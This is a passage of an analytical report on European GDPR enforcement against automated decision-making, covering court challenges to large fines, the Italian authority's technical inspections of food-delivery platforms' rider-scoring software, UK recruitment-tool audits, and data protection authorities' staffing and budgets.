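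Collective actions could reduce this difference. In 2026 a foundation sued Uber in the Netherlands on behalf of drivers in seven countries, over the software that sets their pay and allocates trips. Its summons, Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, contains a preliminary estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour because of the software, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The foundation commissioned this estimate. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber categorically rejects the allegations. The lawsuit goes beyond the Dutch fine, which concerned deactivated accounts, not pay.

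Courts and authorities also depend on each other. Drivers can use an authority's findings when they claim damages, and authorities rely on judgments to decide what counts as a violation. For example, the Austrian ban on KSV1870's scoring was based on the SCHUFA judgment. Courts therefore seem best at settling disputed rules and forcing companies to produce evidence. They are a poor substitute for inspections because they never hear about the applicants who don't sue.

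### Two fifths of the money

Companies use the courts too, mainly against large fines. In May 2026 Alliance Risk, a cyber risk advisory firm, estimated that about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines issued since 2018 had been annulled or was under challenge (PPC Land, 2026). The estimate is based mostly on public trackers, not a systematic search of court files.

The figure of nearly 40 per cent combines two very different groups:

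| Status in May 2026 | Fines | Amount | Share of €7.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulled | Amazon, OpenAI | €761 million | 11% |
| Under appeal | Meta (three fines), TikTok | €2,086 million | 29% |
| Total | Six fines | €2,847 million | 40% |

Fines overturned in court made up only 11 per cent of the money, and nearly all of that was one fine on Amazon. The six fines are about 0.2 per cent of the 2,879 enforcement actions in the dataset, so it would be wrong to conclude that two fifths of the authorities' decisions are unsound.

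The estimate wrongly puts Ireland's share of all fines at 66 per cent; the Irish total of €4.04 billion is 57 per cent of €7.1 billion. It also leaves out Uber's older fines of €10 million and €290 million, which the company is contesting too. Adding these and the August 2026 fine raises the annulled or contested amount to almost €4 billion out of €7.9 billion, or about half. One new appeal can therefore change the result by several percentage points, even if no court has found a mistake.

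A pending appeal is also weak evidence of a decision's quality. If a company spends €5 million on lawyers to fight a €746 million fine, the appeal is worthwhile even with a 1 per cent chance of success. Companies with small fines often pay because a lawyer would cost more. The Berlin and Hamburg fines for unexplained credit refusals are final, perhaps partly because they were small.

Appeals can still delay orders as well as payments. Pending its decision on TikTok's appeal, an Irish court has conditionally suspended the order for the company to stop transferring data to China. PPC Land also cites noyb's criticism that Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of its announced fines. That would be about €24 million if applied to €4.04 billion.

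### Why Amazon's fine fell

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 for how it used personal data for targeted advertising, and ordered it to change its practices. A lower court upheld the decision in March 2025 (CNPD, 2025), but the Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026.

The judges agreed with most of the authority's findings. Amazon had no valid legal basis for its advertising and had violated customers' rights to information, access, correction and erasure, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026). But the judges annulled the fine because the authority had left out two steps.

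The authority had treated negligence as one factor in setting the fine, but had not established that Amazon was at least negligent. In December 2023, more than two years after the decision, the CJEU held in two other cases that an authority may not impose any fine without showing intent or negligence. The Luxembourg court applied this rule retroactively. Retroactive interpretation can also help authorities, as it did when the Austrian authority applied SCHUFA in the KSV1870 case.

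The authority also had to consider whether something milder than a fine would have been enough, but the judges found no sign that it had done so. In court, it had described fines as "the rule" when a company violates the GDPR. The judges excluded a separate charge about the right to object to processing, because the authority had raised it only in the final decision, when Amazon could no longer respond.

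The case is back with the authority, which can impose a new fine if it finds negligence and considers a fine appropriate. CNPD (2026) emphasises that the court endorsed almost all of its approach and that Amazon had complied with the order before the hearing. That is a fair point, since Amazon's customers benefit more from lawful advertising practices than from a payment to the state. But the authority attributes the annulment only to new case law on negligence and does not mention its own failure to consider milder measures. That failure is harder to excuse, because the GDPR already listed those measures in 2021.

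The regulator's lack of practice may have contributed. According to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026), the country's six fines in 2025 ranged from €1,277 to €175,000. The Amazon fine was more than 4,000 times the largest of these. Still, the lower court upheld the decision 15 months after the CJEU's rulings on negligence, so experienced judges missed the problem too.

Neither annulment in the May 2026 estimate means that the company's conduct was lawful. An Italian court annulled the OpenAI fine because it considered the Irish authority responsible for the case. The annulments resulted from failures of procedure and legal analysis, which an authority can avoid with better preparation. A judgment that Amazon's advertising was lawful would have been much more damaging, because it would have ended similar cases elsewhere.

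Courts have upheld other decisions, at least in part. France's highest administrative court upheld a €40 million fine on the advertising company Criteo in March 2026. Three months earlier, it had reduced a fine on Amazon's French logistics company from €32 million to €15 million.

### Is this normal? The comparison with competition law

The European Commission has fined large companies under competition law for decades and has far more experience with economic evidence and appeals than data protection regulators do, but it has still lost some very large cases. The EU's General Court annulled fines of €1.06 billion on Intel and €997 million on Qualcomm in 2022, and one of €1.49 billion on Google over online advertising in September 2024. Together they come to about €3.5 billion, more than four times the GDPR fines in the annulled group. Google's €2.42 billion fine over its shopping service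 was upheld, also in September 2024.

An annulment doesn't have to end a competition case either. In 2023 the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million on Intel for the conduct the court still considered unlawful. Luxembourg's authority could now similarly impose a new fine on Amazon.

These examples show that even a well-resourced regulator can have fines of this size overturned, so the Amazon annulment alone is weak evidence that data protection authorities are unusually bad at their work. The examples are a few famous cases from a much longer list, so they can't establish a normal failure rate. A fair comparison would follow every fine above, say, €10 million in both fields until the final judgment. It would also allow for the age of the cases, since most of the largest GDPR fines are too recent to have gone through all the courts.

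### Clearview AI and fines that nobody collects

A fine can also fail without any appeal when the company has no office or assets within the authority's reach. Clearview AI, an American company, is an example. It has copied billions of photos of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for identifying the people in them. The European cases against it concern the collection and use of these photos, not Article 22.

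| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million for not complying with the 2022 order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines against Clearview total €95.7 million. None of the authorities had announced a payment by October 2025, when noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria. Clearview argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. The Dutch authority has considered holding the company's directors personally liable, which might at least make it harder for them to travel to Europe.

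Clearview did appeal in the United Kingdom. In October 2023 a tribunal overturned the British fine because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement bodies, whose activities the tribunal considered outside the reach of the law. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 7 October 2025. It held that Clearview's processing related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the United Kingdom, which brings a foreign company under British data protection law. This established that the British authority was allowed to act, but almost three and a half years after the fine, the case went back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal, including whether the fine was justified.

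The Dutch fine went unchallenged, so an estimate based on appeals and annulments would count it as secure. Uber's fines are all under appeal, but the Dutch authority is much more likely to collect them, because Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam and has a lot to lose there.

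## Technical inspections and independent tests of compliance

Uber lost its appeal case in Amsterdam largely because it could not prove that employees had properly reviewed the deactivations. A data protection authority does not have to wait for such proof, because it can enter a company's premises and inspect the system itself. Italy's authority, the Garante, did this at two food-delivery companies, Deliveroo and Foodinho (the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish platform Glovo). Its published decisions describe in unusual detail what inspectors saw on the screens.

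### The first inspections in 2019

The authority opened both cases on its own initiative, and its inspectors spent two days at each company in June and July 2019. At Foodinho, they used the accounts of the general counsel and an operations employee to open the platform that manages the riders, according to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021). They found a live map of the riders that refreshed about every 15 seconds, the routes of past deliveries, and data on riders in every country where Glovo, the parent company, operated.

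They also found a spreadsheet with a score for each rider. Foodinho divided the week into one-hour slots, and riders with a higher score could see the calendar earlier and book the better slots. All riders could book in a second round, but only the slots that were left. The company calculated the score from a rider's last 50 orders, using feedback from customers and restaurants, the number of deliveries, and work at busy times, among other things.

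The inspectors learned less about the algorithm that assigned each order to a rider. The parent company had developed it and ran it, and Foodinho could only adjust some local settings. Foodinho said that the algorithm generally chose the rider closest to the pick-up point, and later sent the authority a written description. To check this, inspectors would have needed a large sample of past orders, with the position of every available rider at the time of each order.

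Deliveroo had a similar booking system for its roughly 8,000 Italian riders. Every Monday it opened the calendar to different groups at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. A rider's group depended on how often he worked on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings and whether he turned up for the shifts he had booked. The system recorded his location every 12 seconds while he was online.

The inspectors also found that Deliveroo's system kept recordings of phone calls with riders for one year, although the company's register of data processing stated 28 days, according to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021). Deliveroo corrected the setting within three weeks. It also stopped its Italian employees from seeing the data of riders in other countries, which only an internal rule had forbidden until then.

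### What the authority ordered in 2021

The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021 and Deliveroo €2.5 million in July. Both companies had violated Article 22(3), the rule on safeguards. The authority accepted that Foodinho's automated scoring and order allocation were necessary for its contracts with riders, according to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*. But the company had not offered riders the safeguards, such as human intervention, that this exception requires.

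Both companies had to introduce these safeguards, check regularly that their algorithms produced accurate results, and prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback. Euronews (2021) reported that Foodinho, which then had 19,000 riders in Italy, had 150 days to make the changes.

The authority thus left the most demanding technical work to the companies. It did not measure how often the Foodinho score was wrong or whether customers rated some groups of riders unfairly. This may be reasonable, since a company knows its own software best and should pay for testing it. But an authority still needs someone who can judge whether the company's test was done well.

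The slow procedure also meant that the inspectors' best evidence concerned a booking system that no longer existed. Deliveroo said it had abandoned priority booking in November 2020, almost a year and a half after the inspection and more than eight months before the decision. The authority complained that the company had not explained how its current algorithm for assigning orders worked, but it could only order Deliveroo to explain the new arrangements to its riders.

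### The second Foodinho investigation

On 1 October 2022 a Foodinho rider had a fatal road accident in Florence during a delivery. Two days later the company sent a message to his account saying that it had deactivated him for failing to comply with its terms and conditions. His family made the message public, and the authority opened a new investigation after reading about it in the press.

Foodinho blamed human error. An employee had indeed deactivated the account by hand, to prevent anyone else from using it. But the inspectors found that the software sent the same standard message whenever a rider's status changed, whatever the reason. The problem therefore affected all riders, including those who could have had their accounts restored but received a message that made the deactivation sound final.

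This investigation was more technical than the first. A specialised unit of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, carried out inspections on four days between December 2022 and March 2023. Two more days of inspections followed in July 2023, after the authority received a report about the riders' app. According to ID Tech Wire's *Finding GDPR Violations, Italian Regulator Preemptively Prohibits Firm's Use of Facial Recognition*, findings from IT experts helped prompt the investigation. Inspectors looked at the data passing between the app and the company's servers, opened database tables and exported the results of a search.

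They found a value called "rating", separate from the main score. The company's representatives did not know what it meant. It belonged to a business model that Glovo did not use in Italy, and the app's servers assigned 4.5 to every rider. This harmed nobody directly, but it showed that Foodinho did not fully know what data its system held about its workers. The company deleted the value in January 2024.

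The main score had changed since 2019. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) gives the weights for Florence, which differed from those in other cities:

| Component | 2019 | Florence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customer feedback | 15% | 33% |
| Work at times of high demand | 35% | 17% |
| Missed bookings | – | 5% |
| Feedback from restaurants and shops | 5% | – |
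| "Productivity of the platform" | 35% | – |

The company now used the last 28 days a rider had worked, giving recent days more weight, and compared him with all the other riders in his city. If the lowest score in the city was 4 and the highest was 5, the software stretched this range to run from 0 to 5. A rider with 4.2 would get 1, although his original score was close to everyone else's. Small differences in customer feedback could therefore have a large effect on who got the good shifts.

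Foodinho argued that riders were free to choose when they worked, but its own figures showed that some slots in Rome and Milan were full every day. Riders with low scores, who could book only later, missed out on them. The authority therefore had evidence of the significant effect on riders that Article 22 requires, and did not have to calculate how much money each rider lost.

### An expert report with a flaw in its search

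The inspectors also obtained figures showing that in 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts, usually permanently, and imposed 53,861 blocks, which riders could lift by taking some action. Some blocks had ordinary reasons, such as an expired document or too much cash a rider had not yet handed in. The software imposed them automatically, and an employee became involved only when the rider responded.

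Deactivations were harder to classify. Foodinho submitted an expert report to prove that employees made these decisions, partly on the grounds that there were few enough cases for people to handle. The experts counted 3,768 deactivations between 1 March and 20 December 2022, but the authority's figure for the whole year gave a daily average almost 40 per cent higher. The experts also left out the tens of thousands of blocks, which added to the employees' work.

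The database search behind the report had a more serious flaw. The experts had selected only records that contained an employee's email address in a particular format, so the results would have excluded any deactivation that the software had carried out by itself. Those were the cases that would have disproved the company's claim. The authority discovered the flaw by reading the search command. A lawyer with only the finished report would almost certainly have missed it.

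The report also described manual changes to scores and shifts as evidence of human supervision. Employees made 198 such changes in a week, nationwide and across thousands of riders. The changes showed that employees sometimes corrected the system, but the software still assigned the scores.

The company's data contradicted another of its statements. Foodinho had said it did not deactivate or block riders in Italy for "reassigning" orders, which means refusing an order or giving it up after accepting it. Italian law forbids platforms to exclude riders for this. But in the data Foodinho had provided for the expert report, employees had entered reassignment as the reason for disconnecting riders.

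The inspections had limits too. The authority asked how many people at the Glovo group could see riders' data across borders, and Foodinho refused to answer because it considered this a matter for the parent company and foreign regulators. For order allocation, the authority still relied on the company's list of five factors, such as the rider's vehicle, location and phone battery level. During the July inspection, Foodinho mentioned further factors, including how much cash a rider was carrying. The decision does not describe any test in which inspectors gave the software invented riders or orders and compared the results.

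On discrimination, the authority also gave no figures showing how different groups of riders had fared. It said it was evident that customer feedback could reflect prejudice and that rewarding the number of deliveries could disadvantage riders because of their age, sex or health. Both claims are plausible, and in November 2023 a court in Palermo had found three of the score's four components discriminatory.

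In November 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho €5 million. It found that riders' scores, order allocation, account blocks and at least some deactivations were automated decisions made without the required safeguards. It ordered the company to introduce those safeguards, train its employees and make sure they could overrule the algorithm. It also banned facial recognition of riders, which Foodinho had started using in November 2020.

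### Did the first order fail?

In its second decision, the authority listed the 2021 order as an aggravating factor and said that Foodinho had made no significant change since then. In 2021 the authority had objected that the company stored riders' delivery routes for ten months, yet by 2023 Foodinho had extended the limit to as much as ten years. The company argued that ten months was too short for its tax obligations and for requests from public authorities.

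But for much of this time the order had no legal force. A Milan court annulled it in April 2022, and Italy's highest court reversed that judgment in September 2023. All six inspection days fell between these two rulings, while the annulment was in effect. The order then became final because Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court.

This excuses only part of Foodinho's conduct. The 150 days for making the changes had already passed when the Milan court ruled, and another 14 months passed between the revival of the order and the second fine. In those 14 months, the company removed low ratings and reassignments from its list of possible reasons for deactivation, carried out a risk assessment of the score, and drafted new messages to riders. But it had not yet introduced the messages, and it still had no adequate procedure for contesting automated decisions.

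The first order therefore failed to protect riders, although the authority's analysis survived in court. It failed partly because it was annulled and partly because nobody seems to have checked the system between the 2021 order and the rider's death. A short follow-up inspection in early 2022 could have shown whether Foodinho was complying while the order was still in force.

The fine was probably too low to make much difference. Foodinho said it would not contest the second decision and would pay a reduced fine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Italian law allows a company that settles this way to pay half, which was €2.5 million. That is slightly less than the original 2021 fine and comes to about €68 for each of the 36,545 riders active in 2022. The authority also gave Foodinho 90 more days to comply because the changes were technically complex.

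### Voluntary audits in the United Kingdom

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took a softer approach to recruitment software. It audited consenting companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates, and published the results in November 2024 as *AI tools in recruitment*. ICO audits of this kind rely mainly on documents and interviews with staff.

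The auditors still found serious problems. Some tools allowed recruiters to filter out candidates with certain legally protected characteristics. Others guessed people's gender or ethnicity, often from their names, and the guesses were too inaccurate to use in checking a tool for bias. Some suppliers collected far more data than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of candidates without their knowledge. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part.

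A practical advantage of recommendations is that a supplier may let its engineers talk to the regulator, rather than have its lawyers answer every question as it would if it expected a fine. If the supplier then corrects its product, every employer that uses it benefits. The Berlin and Hamburg fines, by comparison, each concerned a single company's credit decisions.

But companies that agree to an audit probably have more confidence in their products than those that refuse, so the problems may well be worse in the rest of the market. The results also depend on what the companies choose to reveal. If the ICO had examined Foodinho in a voluntary audit, it might have accepted the expert report on human review, because the flaw was visible only in the search command. A promise to follow a recommendation is also weaker than a binding order, and companies don't always follow even binding orders,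 as the Foodinho case shows.

The ICO continued this work in 2026 with draft guidance on automated decisions and another report on recruitment. By then the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had changed the rule it was enforcing, so most employers no longer needed one of the three exceptions to let software reject candidates. They still have to tell candidates about such decisions and offer safeguards like those in Article 22(3). The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

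The Foodinho case would probably have ended similarly under these rules, because the Italian authority accepted the contract exception and objected only to the missing safeguards. The Act removes the mostly legal question of whether automation was necessary but leaves the factual ones. The ICO still has to find out whether a recruiter really considers rejected applications and whether a candidate who objects gets a proper answer. It may therefore need technical evidence in a larger share of its cases, even though the law has become more permissive.

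### Sharing experts between authorities

A small authority can hardly employ specialists in every kind of software. The EDPB therefore runs a Support Pool of Experts, which gives authorities access to outside specialists. Its reports include Gemma Galdon Clavell's 2024 checklist for auditing AI. Under the checklist, auditors first collect documents about the model and map how the whole system uses the model. They then look for points at which bias could enter and test the results for different groups of people. They can finish with an adversarial audit, which examines the system from outside, for example by collecting its results from real users or creating test profiles. Another report for the pool, by Kris Shrishak, covers methods of evaluating bias.

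The checklist goes beyond what the Italian inspectors describe. They did much of the first two steps but did not publish any test of results by group. Such a test would require data on riders' age, sex or origin, some of which the company may not have and should not collect without good reason.

In October 2025 the EDPB held a training course on AI auditing for 50 participants from 24 countries. About two people per country is enough for an authority to have someone who can understand an outside expert's report or notice a misleading database search, but too few for regular inspections of banks, employers and platforms, especially if the same two people also handle data leaks. How useful the course is will depend on whether authorities give participants time to inspect systems, and on how many of them stay.

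### Testing companies with access requests

Researchers have no right to enter a company, but anyone can ask it what data it holds about them and whether it makes automated decisions. The largest test of this kind took place before the GDPR. *The Unaccountable State of Surveillance* (2017), by Norris, de Hert, L'Hoiry and colleagues, describes 184 access requests to public and private organisations in ten European countries. The researchers did not obtain their personal data in 43 per cent of cases, and the organisation did not adequately address the question about automated decisions in 71 per cent.

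That is about 130 inadequate answers from one research project, probably more than the number of fines issued under Article 22 since 2018. The two figures measure different things, and the older law had weaker penalties. Many of the organisations may have made no automated decisions and failed to say so. Still, the problem is very unlikely to have nearly disappeared by the time the GDPR applied.

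Later studies are smaller. *Collectively exercising the right of access* (Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten, 2018) reports widespread violations, based on more than a hundred requests sent by volunteers in the Netherlands. The quality of the answers varied greatly, and the volunteers did not feel they had learned much about how organisations used their data. For *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe, Franke, Söderlund and colleagues had customers ask 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they set premiums. This question is closer to Article 22, although an insurance premium is not always an automated decision with significant effects. The answers again had gaps, and Dexe and colleagues suggest that differences between the language versions of the GDPR may explain some of them.

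No researchers seem to have sent the same question about automated decisions to a large random sample of lenders, employers or platforms since 2018. Without such a study, nobody can calculate what share of violations reaches an authority. Existing studies suggest that very few cases of poor or missing explanations do, since most people who receive a vague letter do nothing further. These studies provide much less evidence about unlawful decisions themselves.

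The Foodinho figures suggest how much can go unreported. The software blocked accounts almost 54,000 times in one year, about one and a half times for every active rider. Yet the authority began its second investigation because of a newspaper story about one man's death, and the decision mentions only one later report. Many of the blocks were probably justified, and riders may have complained to the company, a union or a court instead. But even if only one block in a hundred was wrong, the authority could have received more than 500 complaints about this company alone.

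Access requests also do not expose companies that give a clear but false answer. Foodinho's privacy notice stated that the company created no profiles and made no automated decisions. A researcher who received the same statement in a letter would have recorded a complete and prompt reply. To find out how common false denials are, an authority would have to inspect some of the companies that deny automating their decisions, including some it has received no complaints about.

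## What the authorities say about their staff, money and skills

An authority needs spare staff to inspect companies that nobody has complained about, and most authorities say they have none. They have said so for years in surveys by the EDPB, the European Commission and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). These surveys rely on what the authorities report about themselves, and an authority that wants a bigger budget has a reason to say it is short of money.

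### Who answered the surveys

In 2021 the EDPB collected figures on the authorities' resources for a committee of the European Parliament, according to CNPD's *Resources and Enforcement actions of DPAs*. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that only 14 per cent of the authorities considered their staffing sufficient, and only 18 per cent considered their budget sufficient. Those percentages would be consistent with four and five authorities out of 28.

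The most detailed study is FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024), which the European Commission requested. Interviewees from only six of the 27 EU countries thought their authority had enough staff for its mandatory tasks. The study draws on 70 interviews across all 27 countries between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, FRA spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for international cooperation and one who dealt with complaints or investigations. FRA says it interviewed fewer people at five authorities, but these numbers can't all be right, because three interviews at each of the other 22 would leave only four for those five.

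The Commission also sent the authorities a questionnaire in 2023. FRA's breakdown of the answers implies that, of just under 30 authorities, five had enough staff, nine had enough money and ten had adequate technical resources. The number satisfied with their budget had nearly doubled in two years, but the number with enough staff had barely risen.

### A reason to exaggerate

The heads of the authorities negotiate their budgets with ministries, and an authority that reports having enough staff gains nothing and may get less the next year. The same heads make up the EDPB, which used the 2023 answers to call for more resources and repeated the call in a statement in December 2024. FRA found that intense lobbying by authorities had led to budget increases in some countries.

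Authorities also made this complaint before the GDPR. In 2014, FRA found that most of the authorities it studied called themselves underfunded and understaffed. If authorities say this whatever their budget, we can't use it to judge whether their situation has improved.

There is still good reason to take the answers seriously. At two authorities, legal officers told FRA that they could not start certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers considered the resources sufficient. If the complaints were only a negotiating tactic, we would expect them to come from the managers.

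Governments have also checked some of these claims, and a ministry that may have to pay for new posts has little reason to overstate the need for them. The Dutch justice ministry commissioned three studies, which confirmed the authority's financial problems. In Lithuania, a justice ministry audit in 2021 concluded that the main authority needed 32 more posts, according to the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022), but the authority got 14.

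### Growth on paper

The European Commission gave a more favourable account in its 2024 report. Between 2020 and 2024 every authority gained staff except Czechia's, which shrank by 1 per cent, and Liechtenstein's, which stayed the same size. In 14 countries the increase exceeded 25 per cent. All but one authority received a bigger budget, and 13 budgets grew by more than half.

However, the staff figures for 2024 come from a document that EDPB (2023) adopted in December 2023, so they are plans. Comparing them with the 2023 figures makes a large difference (all numbers are full-time equivalents):

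| Country | 2020 | 2023 | Plan for 2024 | Growth to 2023 | Planned growth to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 145 | 220 | 260 | 52% | 79% |
| France | 225 | 288 | 298 | 28% | 32% |
| Germany (all authorities) | 912 | 1,100 | 1,095 | 21% | 20% |
| Bulgaria | 65 | 77 | 102 | 18% | 57% |
| Netherlands | 184 | 208 | 260 | 13% | 41% |
| Italy | 134 | 146 | 178 | 9% | 33% |
| Poland | 254 | 264 | 344 | 4% | 35% |

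The EDPB gives complete figures for ten countries whose authorities planned to have more than 100 staff. Seven of the ten show growth of more than 25 per cent by 2024, but only Ireland, France and Sweden had passed 25 per cent by 2023.

Authorities don't always fill the posts they plan for. The Dutch authority expected to grow to 212 staff in 2022 but ended up with about 174, fewer than in 2020. Italian law provided for 200 posts at the country's authority at that time, but 61 were empty. Estonia's authority had filled only 16 positions because it lacked the money for more, and its annual staff turnover had been over 30 per cent for about two years.

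The budget percentages don't appear to be adjusted for inflation either. Prices rose sharply in these years, especially in central Europe, so the increases of 8 per cent in Czechia and 11 per cent in Hungary were almost certainly cuts in real terms.

### Two IT experts

An authority's total staff is a poor guide to whether it can examine a scoring model, because most employees are lawyers. When the browser company Brave counted the specialists who investigated technology in 2020, only six national authorities had more than ten, and seven EU countries had just one or two, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*. Brave has an interest in strict enforcement because it markets its browser as protecting privacy, but that interest is less likely to have biased a headcount than an opinion.

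That count is more than six years old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one since. The EDPB's figures combine technologists with all other staff, even for Ireland, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Italy, which handle many of the most important cases. This omission is strange because authorities have cited their lack of technical knowledge in almost every request for money. They could easily report the number of technologists every year.

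The interviews suggest that the shortage persisted until at least 2023. Interviewees in almost ten countries told FRA that they had too few IT experts, and one authority had only two. If both stayed and needed three months to examine a lender's scoring system, they could examine four a year, and a random sample of 50 lenders would take them more than 12 years.

At eight or more authorities, IT specialists left for better-paid jobs in the private sector once the authority had trained them. Civil service rules prevent some authorities from offering competitive salaries, and several have to recruit through general competitions that tend to attract generalists. Adding posts is of limited use under these conditions. Paying a few specialists more might achieve more, but one interviewee complained that their authority could not do this, although some other public agencies could.

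Some authorities also could not afford portable devices for securing digital evidence, and two could investigate only in the capital because travel cost too much. One asked notaries to carry out inspections elsewhere, but the notaries' inspections were often useless, so its own staff had to go anyway.

Seven authorities found it useful to hire outside help. Malta's authority uses contractors for complicated forensic work, and Ireland's has a framework contract with a company that fills gaps in its IT skills. Outside help makes sense for rare tasks, but some interviewees considered it only a temporary measure, because it can't continue without adequate funding.

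### Why complaints come first

Article 57 GDPR requires authorities to handle every complaint and investigate it "to the extent appropriate". A complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court under Article 78. Nobody can sue an authority in this way for failing to discover a lending system that has attracted no complaints. It is therefore safer for an understaffed authority to postpone its own investigations than to neglect a complaint, even one about a neighbour's camera.

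Even a small increase in complaints can sharply reduce the time an authority has for its own cases. Suppose an authority has 20 investigators, each of whom can deal with 150 complaints a year. If it receives 2,400 complaints, they occupy 16 investigators and leave four for the authority's own cases. If complaints rise by a fifth to 2,880, they occupy just over 19 investigators and leave less than one. At 3,000, they occupy all 20. Hiring four more investigators at the start, a 20 per cent increase in staff, would have doubled the authority's capacity for its own cases.

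Most of FRA's interviewees described something similar. One said of the complaints, "We are dealing with trees, instead of the forest." Germany's authorities, which had by far the largest combined budget in the EU, told the EDPB in 2022 that they could do only basic processing of complaints and data breach reports.

The Commission is less sympathetic and points out that authorities may decide how to divide their resources among their tasks. The words "to the extent appropriate" support this view, because a trivial complaint doesn't need a full investigation. But since the SCHUFA ruling, an authority that rejects a complaint quickly may spend more time in court later.

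Better organisation can also help. Denmark's authority mapped its procedures and removed unnecessary steps, and its processing times fell from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. This left more time for advice and prevention. The authority also records its cases uniformly to help it choose targets for inspection. One interviewee who described this method thought it might be more interesting to supervise "those who we never hear from" than organisations that report many data breaches.

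### More complaints because of AI

The pressure has grown since FRA's interviews, most of which took place before chatbots were in common use. After a meeting in Dublin in July 2026, EDPB (2026) said that complaints to authorities had risen considerably in number and complexity, partly because of the increased use of AI. It said this further strained already stretched resources and limited every authority's ability to carry out its tasks. The authorities discussed lending staff to the one leading a cross-border case and called for more joint operations.

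The EDPB gave no figures and did not explain how AI increases complaints. People may be complaining about AI systems, or they may be using chatbots to write complaints about anything. The difference matters for staffing because regulators need technologists to handle complaints about AI systems, but need a faster way of sorting complaints if chatbots are producing many more about things like unwanted emails.

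The Dutch data protection authority received more than 13,500 complaints and tips in 2025, 75 per cent more than the year before, according to DutchNews' *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026). None of the countries in the staffing table planned to increase their authority's staff that fast in a single year. But most of the complaints concerned organisations that would not disclose or delete people's data, and the law firm Linklaters (2026) also mentions cameras at work and tracking software. These are old problems, so AI may have increased the number of complaints more than it changed their subjects.

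Complaints can also help an authority choose its own cases. In early 2026 the Dutch authority opened a formal investigation into how organisations comply with the right of access, one of the main subjects of the complaints. The investigation could help people who receive no explanation of an automated refusal, but only if they know to ask for one.

### People who don't know their rights

Nearly two in five people surveyed for the Dutch data protection authority did not know about the right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026). The research firm Invior carried out the survey, and the authority published the results in April 2026. The true share may be higher, since it is easier to say yes to a survey question about a right than to remember the right when a bank refuses a loan.

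Not knowing about the right is only one of several reasons why people don't complain. Suppose that software wrongly refuses 1,000 loan applicants. Half of them realise that no person was involved, 60 per cent of those know about the right, and 5 per cent of those who know complain to the authority. The authority receives 15 complaints. If everyone knew about the right, it would receive 25. If lenders also made the automation obvious to every applicant, it would receive 50, still only one in 20 of the people affected. All the numbers except the 60 per cent are invented. Still, it seems likely that information campaigns alone would leave most violations unreported.

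(People can also complain without having heard of Article 22. The Berlin credit card customer needed only to be annoyed that the bank would not explain its decision.)

In this example, a campaign that told everyone about the right would increase complaints by two thirds, and the authority would have to handle all of them. Unless it hired more people, it would have less time to look for systems that nobody has noticed.

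### Does more money produce more decisions?

If a shortage of staff is the main obstacle, authorities that grow faster should take more corrective measures. For four countries, the EDPB's figures allow a rough comparison between 2020 and 2022:

| Country | Growth in staff | Corrective decisions in 2020 | Corrective decisions in 2022 | Growth in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 15% | 208 | 258 | 24% |
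| Germany | 15% | 2,594 | 3,261 | 26% |
| Italy | 10% | 135 | 222 | 64% |
| Spain | 7% | 537 | 774 | 44% |

The two authorities whose staff grew by the smallest percentage increased their decisions the most. There is no clear link between budgets and decisions either. Estonia's budget almost doubled between 2020 and 2024, but its corrective decisions rose by only 13 per cent in the first two of those years. Slovenia's budget grew by 17 per cent and its decisions by 31 per cent. The Greek authority, whose budget fell, made 51 corrective decisions in 2022, three times as many as the Dutch authority.

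Four countries are too few to show that money makes no difference, and their decisions are hardly comparable. Estonia's authority made 332 decisions in 2022, about 21 for each of its 16 filled positions, while the Dutch authority made one for every ten employees. This roughly 200-fold difference doesn't measure productivity, because some decisions take far more work than others. A reprimand for a badly placed camera may take an afternoon, and the Dutch authority was already working on the Uber case.

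How active an authority looks also depends on whether one counts investigations or fines. Portugal's authority opened 2,037 investigations in 2025 but imposed two fines, worth €47,000 in total, according to PPC Land (2026). Slovakia's authority described its staffing as very critical in 2022, yet in 2025 it issued more fines than any other authority in Europe.

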